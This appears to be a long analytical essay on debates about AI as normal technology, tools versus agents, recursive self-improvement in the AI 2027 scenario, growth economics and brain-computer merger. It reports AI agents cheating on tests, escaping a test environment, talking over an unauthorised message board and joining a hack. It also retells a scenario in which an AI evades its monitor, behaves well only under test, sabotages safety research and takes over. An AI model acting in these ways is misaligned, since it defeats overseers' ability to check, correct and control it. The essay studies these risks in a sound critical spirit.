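In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said they were making two largely separate cases. Their economic case is that better AI won't remove the barriers to diffusion. Their safety case is that people can control AI without aligning it, which "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted only the economic case. He agreed that AI would affect jobs slowly but worried far more about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Replying in the *AI as Normal Technology* newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan granted that attackers don't have to wait for organisations' slow adoption of AI. Their answer on misuse rests instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on resilience (preparing society to absorb harms and recover from them).

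In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. The 2025 guide had argued that even this would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie largely outside the technology. But it conceded in a footnote that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened.

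Their most recent statement is more modest about control. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announced a new research organisation in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan favour "a broad portfolio of defenses" that includes alignment. The original essay never opposed alignment, so this isn't a reversal, but nothing in the announcement suggests that control is easy.

The prediction that humans will stay in charge is also in tension with Kapoor and colleagues' wish to loosen some of the bottlenecks that slow AI's benefits. Clinical trials take years, for example, so they ask how far computer simulation and reformed regulation could speed up drug testing. Faster testing would help patients, but some bottlenecks consist of people checking things, and removing each one takes away a little of the friction that was supposed to keep humans in charge. Whoever redesigns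 the process has to decide which checks to keep, so the prediction increasingly depends on their choices.

### Three ways to build a tool on purpose

Holden Karnofsky proposed the best-known version of deliberate restraint while running the charity evaluator GiveWell. He assessed the Singularity Institute, which hoped to make a superintelligent agent safe by giving it exactly the right goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) wrote that this was extraordinarily dangerous because even a small mistake in the goals could be fatal, and suggested that nobody needed to build an agent at all.

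Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores them and displays the best, leaving the driver free to ignore it. Both a tool and an agent begin by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including A's likely side effects and the alternatives, while the agent carries out A. Karnofsky's tool lacks only the ability to execute its own plans, and can be as general and intelligent as engineers can make it. He also argued that such a program has no overarching goal of its own, and so no reason to mislead its user.

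K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, removed a different property in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). His model, "comprehensive AI services", replaces one general mind with many systems that each perform a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a chip, with limited time and resources. Some develop new services. Together they can do anything an AGI could, but no single system has both broad ability and open-ended goals of its own. A service may act without approval as long as its task is bounded. Drexler didn't claim this would make agents harmless. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

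In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre uses the letters of AGI to define it as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess program is superhuman but narrow, and a chatbot that needs constant supervision is general but not autonomous. He wants to prevent systems that have all three properties at or above the level of the most capable humans, because they could replace people wholesale. His "Tool AI" lacks at least one of the three, and engineers must make it more controllable the more capable it is. He would enforce this with limits on computing power and stricter liability. He doesn't rule out more independent systems forever, but thinks humanity should choose them deliberately, after learning how to build them safely.

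| Proposal | What it removes | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | The power to carry out plans | General and superhuman intelligence |
| Drexler | Broad ability and open-ended goals in a single system | Action within a bounded task, and general ability across many systems |
| Aguirre | The combination of high autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence | Systems that lack at least one of the three |

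The Utah agent that renews prescriptions acts without a doctor's approval, so it isn't a tool by Karnofsky's definition. But its task is narrow, so it fits both Drexler's model and Aguirre's. People can therefore look at the same system and disagree about whether AI has remained a tool.

### Why tools turn into agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in 2012 that a program which only gives advice is much harder to make safe than it sounds, because it has to summarize reasoning too large for people to check. If a chess computer recommends a move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a program recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a cure for cancer, no human can check by hand how the protein will fold, so the user has to trust the advice. And if engineers score the program on how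 pleased users are with its explanations, it will tend to give explanations that please them, whether or not they are true.

Yudkowsky also denied that software normally works by giving advice. A car applies stability control without the driver's approval, and a trading program places its orders in microseconds. Programmers leave people out of decisions wherever consulting them is more trouble than it is worth.

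In 2016, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern turned this observation into an economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a human step takes a fraction h of a process's total time, speeding up the other steps can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a person takes up half the time needed for a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed.

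The pressure to remove the person also grows as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes 50 minutes to plan a patient's treatment and a doctor takes 10 minutes to review the plan. Dropping the review would cut the total from 60 minutes to 50, which is hardly worth the risk. If a new model plans the treatment in 5 minutes, the review takes up two thirds of the 15-minute total, and a rival hospital that skipped it could plan treatments three times as fast.

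Human review may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves the machine suggested. According to Gwern, by about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who rarely overrule a machine also lose the ability to judge when they should.

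Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as faster. An agent that only reports its findings is a tool, so the best agent can't be worse than the best tool if it has enough data to learn when acting helps. Acting often helps, because a system that can choose its own data and experiments learns more from less data. A medical trial that can stop once the answer is clear, for example, often needs only a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would. But this argument compares how well systems perform a task and leaves out the harm their mistakes cause. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there.

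An AI tool could become an agent without anyone deciding to build one. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator said he usually writes a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan might well recommend putting itself in charge, because the AI is often the most effective resource its owner has. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, training AI to be more effective also tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its developers intended. It cites OpenAI's model o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

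Karnofsky had anticipated that developers might build agents in a race for power. He argued that anyone reckless enough to do so would be unlikely to install carefully designed goals either, so the remedy was to prevent people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair answer to the institute he was criticising, but it doesn't show that people will be content with tools.

### Agents in 2026, and limits on delegation

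Karnofsky's view has done badly as a forecast. He thought tools should be the default expectation for AGI because practically all software could run as a tool. But companies now sell agents too, and customers want them for the reasons Gwern gave. Narayanan and Kapoor were also too cautious about agents. In April 2025 they described unreliability as a major barrier to useful agents. By May 2026, they and three colleagues had reported in their newsletter mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

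The article examined Google's announcement that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long, and in an earlier run the agents had appeared to cheat, so Google added safeguards and started again. People had specified the task in great detail and limited how the agents could do it, then left them to work alone. Narayanan and Kapoor would call this system a tool under human control, while by Karnofsky's definition it would be an agent.

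Delegation has also gone much further in software than in medicine, where Ardic found mostly prototypes and technical validation. Developers can easily test code and discard what fails, but a wrong prescription is hard to catch in advance and hard to undo. Both sides can explain this pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep close control of high-stakes work, while Gwern expects people to delegate it later.

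They also agree about more than their conclusions suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor concede Gwern's economic argument against the strictest kind of oversight when they write that a firm with a person approving every action will lose to its rivals. But they argue that firms can limit what an agent can do without slowing it down. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that stop trading when prices move too far. This does not require a person to approve each trade, which would be impossible. Utah's restrictions on its prescription agent work in a similar way.

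Setting a limit like that requires knowing how the agent fails. If an agent is wrong in one case in twenty and the errors all involve, say, kidney patients, the hospital can send those patients to a doctor. If the errors fall anywhere, it is much harder to know what to forbid. This is one reason to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. In a paper that the Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes, Kapoor, Narayanan and a colleague proposed that developers do this because reliability has lagged behind.

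Limits can also fail. In July 2026, swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company's systems. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) cites the episode to explain the public's grim mood. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Control without alignment now looks considerably harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in 2025, because the limits failed at a leading developer during a test of hacking ability, when it had every reason to expect trouble. One could still blame ordinary security mistakes, which their approach allows for and better engineering would fix.

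A limit on AI can also stay in place after the person responsible for it has stopped making decisions. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most big decisions. The author doubts that "normal technology" is the right name for that. An executive who can overrule the system, understands its reasons and sometimes overrules it is still using a tool. If she never overrules it, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the advice is always good or she has lost the ability to judge it.

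Liability and regulation can keep competitors from abandoning safe limits that cost money, but they have little effect in war. An army whose drones are destroyed while waiting for permission can't sue the enemy for being less careful. Gwern's argument is strongest for military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. Gwern writes that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that by 2019 Pentagon papers had moved from promising human control of each decision towards weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

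## How might AI become a transformative force in its own right?

The commercial and military pressures that Gwern describes could remove people from decisions gradually, over decades. Most advocates of the transformative framing expect a faster change, because they think AI will improve AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design another better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

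Good also thought that the machine's designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. Modern developers instead train large networks on huge amounts of data, and often can't explain why those networks behave as they do. This makes Good's condition about control harder to meet than he probably expected.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set a much lower bar than Good. Besides defining transformative AI by its effects, he listed three developments, any one of which would probably qualify:

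- AI does all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.
- AI can do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- An AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons drives a change of that size by itself.

An AI that excelled at designing experiments could therefore be transformative even if it were poor at most other jobs. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036. But *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) notes that some writers apply the term to changes on the scale of electricity and others to far more drastic ones.

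### When faster research feeds on itself

Good's argument leaves open how fast the explosion would be and whether it might stop. Suppose a team needs 12 months to make an AI advance that doubles the speed of its research, and each later advance doubles the speed again. The table shows how many months each advance takes, depending on how quickly the work gets harder.

| Work needed for each new advance | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Result |
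|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | Explosion |
| 1.5 times as much | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | Slower explosion |
| Twice as much | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Steady progress |
| Three times as much | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | Fizzle |

If each advance multiplies research speed by s and the work needed for the next one by d, then each advance takes d/s times as long as the one before. Advances come faster and faster, without limit, if d is smaller than s, and more and more slowly if d is larger. In the last row, the team works eight times as fast on the fourth advance as on the first, but takes more than three times as long to make it. Yudkowsky treats the intelligence explosion as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself.

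Some parts of research may not speed up at all. If every advance in the first row also needs two months of experiments, the times become 14, 8, 5 and 3.5 months, and they never fall below two. Progress would still be very fast, but its pace would level off at about one advance every two months.

The ratio d/s can also change, since researchers usually find the easy improvements first. But a speed-up can still produce an enormous change before it fades. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, gives an example. Suppose human researchers halve the cost of training a certain kind of model every year, and would reach the limits of what is possible after five to ten years. If AI made research 100 times as fast, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, and research would reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days. By then the cost would have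 fallen by a factor of between 32 and about 1,000.

### The mechanism in *AI 2027*

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure its success with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take.

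| Time in the scenario | What AI does at OpenBrain | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps people write code | 1.5 |
| Early 2027 | Agent-2 works in teams, each managed by a human researcher | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 does all the coding | 4 |
| Mid-2027 | Agent-3 does most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 does research better than any person | 50 |

Coding comes first because programs are relatively easy to check. To estimate when this step would happen, the team extended METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. They assumed that the length would double in four months and that each later doubling would be 15 per cent easier. If "easier" means that each doubling takes 15 per cent less time, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 27 months, so this assumption is a major reason the estimated date is early. The team made it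 partly because they expected AI to be helping with the research already, and because they thought a two-month task is not much harder than a one-month task.

Automating coding would not be enough to automate AI research. In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI called Agent-3 in March 2027. Together they do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times their speed. Yet the company's research advances only four times as fast, because it still has to run experiments and because Agent-3 lacks "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. OpenBrain then uses its automated programmers to build training exercises that teach this skill.

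The team estimated that humans alone would need about three and a half years to get from a superhuman programmer to a superhuman AI researcher. A constant research speed multiplier of 5 would shorten that to about eight months. But the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 along the way, as each improvement speeds up the next, so the step takes about four months, or five in the story. The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms. About half of AI progress used to come from adding computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

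By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people and make 50 times as much progress as human researchers would with the same computers. The second figure is perhaps the boldest in the scenario, since it requires Agent-4 to learn about 50 times as much from each hour of computing. Better research taste would help, but the figure becomes less plausible the more the answers depend on large experiments. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge great uncertainty and think the developments of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

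### How people lose the ability to check

OpenBrain's staff lose control because they can no longer tell whether their systems are honest. Training rewards answers that look good to whoever grades them. The grader can catch a lie on a well-defined programming problem, but a flattering answer to a vague question about strategy or safety may score as highly as a true one. So although the staff see fewer lies as training goes on, they can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying.

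In the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-3 also stops reasoning in written English and instead passes itself long lists of numbers, which people can't read but which can carry over a thousand times as much information. It produces more in a day than people can check in several, so the company uses older AI to monitor newer AI. But the newer Agent-4 can predict what the older model will approve. Agent-4 behaves well when it recognises a test, and plans to build a successor that serves its own goals.

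OpenBrain finds signs of this. When researchers add random noise to Agent-4's network, Agent-4 gets better at some safety research, as though it had been devoting part of its ability to sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception. The evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind.

This part of the mechanism depends on a technical guess about whether AI will still reason mostly in readable English when it automates research. If it does, Kokotajlo and colleagues say, people will notice misalignment much more easily, and the story will be more hopeful. Research could then speed up without people losing the ability to check it.

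### The two endings

In October 2027 someone leaks the warning about Agent-4 to the press, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. The story then branches depending on how they vote.

In one ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to continue using an AI system called Agent-4. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which gains influence through ordinary lobbying and very good advice. By mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always agree with it. The American and Chinese AIs then arrange a peace treaty that secretly serves their own goals, and a new system, Consensus-1, replaces both. In 2030, when people are in the way of its expanding factories, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

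In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link between the copies of Agent-4, questions them separately and catches them contradicting one another. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English. Progress is much slower, since Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20, compared with the 70 Agent-4 could have reached. Safer-1's successors become superintelligent and remain aligned. Poverty disappears, but the committee holds enormous power over everyone else and might or might not give it up.

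Even in this ending, humans have only weak control. By April 2028 researchers can't keep up with the AI, which has written most of the tests and arguments meant to show that it is safe. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider the ending's technical assumptions optimistic and don't recommend it as a plan. Slowing down is also easier in this ending because OpenBrain has a clear lead over its American rivals, and the president can close their projects and sell OpenBrain most of their computers. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only a month behind, which seemed more realistic by early 2026. With rivals that close, a company that slows down alone will soon lose its lead.

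### Are the bottlenecks inside or outside the AI?

In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project argues that they studied the most cautious users of AI, while the boldest will set the pace. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a program that predicts sepsis, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor give a figure of 12 per cent for second opinions on a diagnosis. The difference probably reflects different questions or different groups of doctors, and neither figure shows how often the chatbot changed a treatment.

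The AI Futures Project's argument depends only on AI companies, governments and armed forces adopting AI early, not on hospitals doing so. An AI company can use a new model for research on the day the model finishes training, and few regulations prevent this. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI affects society when people deploy it, so faster research inside a company doesn't matter much by itself. The AI Futures Project thinks a company with superintelligence could use it to overcome obstacles to deployment outside the company, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

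The main question is whether better AI would remove bottlenecks or only reach them sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor think that much valuable knowledge comes only from testing things, such as drugs or economic policies, on people and organisations, and that societies will rightly limit such experiments. The AI Futures Project attributes much of the delay to AI's poor ability to learn from limited data. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, while a teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. If AI learned from data at least as efficiently as a person, it would need far fewer experiments.

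Although the teenager in the driving example starts with sixteen years' experience of the physical world, the example shows that a process can seem unavoidably slow when the real cause is an inefficient learner. But learning efficiently from data helps only if the data exist. Nobody can find out this year how many patients given a new drug today will be alive in five years. AI might choose better drugs, so that fewer trials fail, or find early signs that predict survival, but researchers would still have to check those signs against how long real patients lived.

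*AI 2027* includes some of these outside bottlenecks in its scenario. Even with superintelligence, new medicines move through the US drug regulator at a pace it calls "excruciatingly slow". Factories grow quickly only after America and China, each afraid of the other, set up special economic zones where they waive the usual rules. *AI 2027* therefore accepts that institutions can hold AI back, but predicts that governments will remove the obstacles under military pressure. Research on AI's abilities can't settle that prediction, because it is about politics.

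The factories are another uncertainty. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts by converting a tenth of America's car factories, which might produce 100,000 robots a month. The robots help build more factories, and *AI 2027* suggests that such an economy could double within a year, compared with about twenty years for today's economy. It points out that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. The comparison is weak, because a car factory buys its steel, electronics and power from elsewhere, and a robot economy would eventually have to make all of those too.

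Despite their disagreements, Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project both expect AI to take over AI research gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. But the AI Futures Project points out that progress can be extremely fast even without a sudden jump. This poses a problem for Narayanan's later position that his framework holds until there is a "discontinuity", because research could accelerate smoothly and still leave institutions no time to adapt.

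Their disagreement about control also stems largely from different expectations of how capable AI will become. The AI Futures Project accepts that limits and monitoring could work indefinitely if AI stayed weak and showed little initiative, and that they would provide extra time while AI was close to human level. It thinks these methods would fail against superintelligence, much as a good password fails against a determined intelligence service. Intelligence agencies therefore also try to make sure that their own staff are loyal, and the equivalent for AI is alignment.

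### Transformation and autonomy are separate claims

The transformative framing combines a claim about AI's effects with a claim about who is in charge, and either could be true without the other. AI could design new medicines, materials and power stations while people decided which designs to use. Karnofsky's definition allows for this, since he thought human scientists working with AI might make faster progress than AI alone. Drexler's AI services would fit the definition too. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, foresaw machines that could replace people in any function of an organisation, but discussed the effects only in economic terms.

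AI could also take over decisions from people without speeding up economic growth. If a welfare office let a program settle every claim and nobody could overrule it, claimants could no longer have a person decide their case, but the national economy would hardly change. Denning worries about a mild version of this with customer service robots.

People can also formally approve an AI's plans without being in control of it. By mid-2028, Agent-5 has taken over the system meant to monitor it, and the people who approve its plans no longer understand its work well enough to refuse.

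### Would a growth explosion need machines in charge?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that transformation and autonomy must go together once growth becomes fast enough. They use the same kind of model as Growiec and colleagues, in which output needs both physical capital and thinking. If machines can do all the thinking, output becomes roughly proportional to K, the stock of computers and robots:

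Y ≈ aK

Here Y is output and a stays roughly constant. A society can keep building computers and robots much faster than its population grows, so output could eventually grow as fast as K does. Growiec and Prettner take the historical pace of improvement in computing hardware as their guide. This is 20 to 30 per cent a year, about ten times the usual growth rate of the world economy. If some essential thinking still needs people, output instead depends on how many people there are, how skilled they are and how much technology helps them, all of which grow much more slowly.

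They also count running companies, governments and armies as essential thinking. If people keep doing this work, they become the bottleneck, however fast everything else goes. A growth explosion therefore requires an "AI takeover", in which AI makes the most important decisions "without the possibility of humans to interfere". If people stay in charge, AI can still raise growth, but it can't cause an explosion.

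The argument is valid if more output always needs more human decisions. Suppose an official must approve every new factory and can handle 200 a year. Then at most 200 can open each year, even if robots could build 20,000. But if she approves a design once and sets rules for where companies may build it, her time no longer limits the number of factories. People already govern large economies mostly through general rules, budgets and appointments. Growiec and Prettner assume that high-level decisions can't cover more output in this way, or at least not enough to remove the limit.

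Their growth rates also leave more time for human decisions than the word "explosion" suggests. At 30 per cent a year, an economy doubles in about two years and eight months. A parliament would struggle to keep its laws up to date, but it could still debate and vote many times before the next doubling. The argument is much stronger for an economy that doubles every few weeks, which Kokotajlo and colleagues think might eventually be possible.

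Growiec and Prettner also assume that energy and other physical inputs won't hold growth back, because enough investment can overcome some of the limits. If electricity or minerals run short, growth may be modest rather than explosive even after people have handed every decision to machines. They also assume full automation, though they need it only in production or in research, not both.

Two of the AI Futures Project's scenarios seem to contradict Growiec and Prettner's conclusion. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, growth is "stratospheric" while a human committee still controls the AI. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe, combines explosive growth with a cautious, reversible transition. Both are stories, so they can't show that the combination would work. Growiec and Prettner could also answer that the committee controls the AI only in name, since it relies on advice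 it can't check.

Even if growth required AI to make nearly all the decisions, people might still be able to take that power back. Shareholders leave almost every decision to a company's managers but can dismiss them. Growiec and Prettner's point about bottlenecks explains why people would delegate decisions, but not why they must lose the power to reverse them. For that loss of power, Growiec and Prettner rely on other arguments, including that AI with open-ended goals would resist being switched off and that anyone who kept a slower human check would lose out to competitors. The argument about competition is close to Gwern's, and it too is weaker where a law or treaty binds all the competitors to the same check.

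## What would merging with machines involve, and would it keep people in charge?

Advocates of merger would rather speed people up than let competition remove slow human checks. If human and machine thinking became a single process, nobody would have to choose between machine speed and human decisions. But "merger" covers at least four different things, and not all of them would remove the need to choose.

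### Four things called merger

The loosest version of merging is everyday dependence on AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, counted this as merging in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He wrote that the merge had already begun, because phones tell people what to do and search engines determine what they think. He added that it might involve electrodes in the brain, or that people might "just become really close friends with a chatbot".

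People could merge with machines through brain-computer interfaces, gradual replacement, or uploading. A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a computer and reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it. In gradual replacement, artificial parts take over the brain's functions one after another.

| Version | What does the thinking | Does it exist in late 2026? | Post-human? |
|---|---|---|---|
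| Everyday dependence | A living brain that leans on software | Yes | No |
| Brain-computer interface | A living brain with a direct link to a computer | In trials, for patients | No |
| Gradual replacement | A brain that is partly, then wholly, artificial | No | Once it no longer needs the living part |
| Uploading | A computer | No | Yes |

"Post-human" here strictly means a mind that descends from a human one but no longer needs a living human brain. Vance calls Noland Arbaugh, the first Neuralink recipient, "the closest thing we have to a cyborg", but Arbaugh isn't post-human. Altman's wide definition makes it easy to confuse one row of the table with another. For example, people's dependence on their phones isn't evidence that anyone will be able to copy a brain.

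### Kurzweil's trend and Altman's conflict

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil argued that information technology had doubled its performance about every two years for more than a century, and would keep doing so after today's chips reached their limits. At that rate, performance grows about a millionfold in forty years. Based on this trend, he predicted that by 2029 machines would pass the Turing test, conversing as convincingly as a person. He also predicted that tiny robots would circulate in the blood by the late 2030s, and that the "singularity" would follow by 2045.

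*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps the first and last of those dates. In it, the robots connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers outside the head. Kurzweil compares this to the growth of the neocortex in our ancestors, which made language possible but stopped when skulls could get no bigger. Denning thinks Kurzweil turned a machine takeover into a merger in the new book to make the idea more appealing. This is a little unfair, because the 2005 book already described the singularity as a merger of biological thinking with technology.

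Denning mainly criticizes Kurzweil for making three doubtful assumptions. One is that large language models can develop into AGI even though they fabricate things. That objection has weakened since Denning made it in 2025, because AI agents now complete long programming projects with little help. Another is that whenever one technology stops improving exponentially, a new one will be ready to take over. This assumption is a bigger problem for merger than for AI, because putting robots in the blood requires medical advances that a trend in computing can't predict.

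Denning considers the last assumption, that intelligence is computable, the most serious. Nobody knows how to describe common sense or a practised skill in a form a computer can process. If he is right, uploading is affected most, because an upload would have only a computer, whereas someone with an implant would still have a living brain to do what a computer can't.

Altman saw merging as a way to avoid conflict. He assumed that superhuman AI would arrive, and reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will fight. Merging would put humans and AI on the same team. Otherwise, people might be only the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

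But merging removes the rival only if nobody builds separate AI. Separate AI is much easier to build because it doesn't require surgery, and Altman's own company builds it. A merger would therefore need limits on unmerged AI, and if people could enforce those limits, they would have much less reason to merge.

Altman hasn't dropped the idea. In 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar reported. In May 2026 he said OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them, which The Nation (2026) contrasts with his 2017 essay. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because tools that augment people could be a step towards merger, as Vinge thought. But the essay also said that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants, which is harder to reconcile with the 2026 statement because few people would describe a descendant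 as a tool.

### What implants can do in late 2026

Elon Musk makes a narrower claim that is easier to check. He has said that Neuralink's long-term purpose is to let people become "symbiotic with AI", and that the obstacle is bandwidth, the rate at which information can pass between brain and computer. He said that communicating through our fingers is "just too slow".

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated how fast people actually produce information. They measured it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A letter of English carries only about one bit, because the letters before it make it easy to guess. An advanced typist who writes 120 words a minute therefore produces

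2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

The same conversion works for implants that produce text. Most of their users are paralysed, often by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that attacks the nerve cells controlling movement. Neuralink's pivotal trial is for people with ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*).

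| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing implant, top speed of one participant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, typing with imagined finger movements | 40 | 3.3 |
| UC Davis speech implant, average in home use | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink speech implant, one participant's first week | 75 | 6.3 |
| University of California, San Francisco, speech implant (2023) | 78 | 6.5 |
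| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's goal for speech | 140 | 11.7 |
| Narrator speaking at a comfortable pace | 160 | 13 |

The strongest evidence comes from UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026). Surgeons gave Casey Harrell, a 47-year-old with ALS, an implant with 256 electrodes in a brain region that coordinates speech. When he tries to speak, software translates his brain activity into text. Over nearly two years, he used it at home without researchers present for more than 3,800 hours and produced about 183,000 sentences. In controlled tests with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got more than 99 per cent of words right.

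Neuralink's figure of 75 words a minute comes from one participant, with an error in 5.8 per cent of words. 江流川 (2026) points out in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that the company hasn't published a full paper, and that it is unclear whether 75 was an average or a peak, or whether the participant chose the words. Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes, according to Basenor's *Neuralink Helps ALS Patient Speak Again in His Own Voice*. That is four times as many as Harrell's device has, but the speed is only about a third higher. A comparison of two people is only a hint, but it doesn't suggest that speed rises in proportion to the number of electrodes.

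The slower methods are useful too. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes an implant that lets people type by attempting finger movements, after practicing with as few as 30 sentences. In September 2026, the first user of a Paradromics implant talked to her grandchildren on the phone in words she chose herself.

Neuralink's best results are for moving a cursor. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), several participants have exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second that the company gives for an ordinary mouse user. These scores depend heavily on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* gives only about 5 to 6 bits per second for a mouse and less than 0.5 for the Brainfingers interface.

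After Neuralink's second implant, Musk predicted that the company would beat the record for such devices "by orders of magnitude". Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* compares his claims with a 2017 Stanford study, whose best participant reached 3.7 bits per second. Going from 3.7 to a little over 10 bits per second in nine years is real progress, but it is less than a threefold gain, short of the tenfold gain that even one order of magnitude would require.

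Other companies are trying to avoid opening the skull. Synchron's implant reaches the brain through a blood vessel, and by June 2026 the company was preparing its own pivotal trial (Tech Times, *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI*, 2026). Kurzweil now advises Subsense, a start-up whose interface would use nanoparticles taken in through the nose (Oreskovic, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, 2026).

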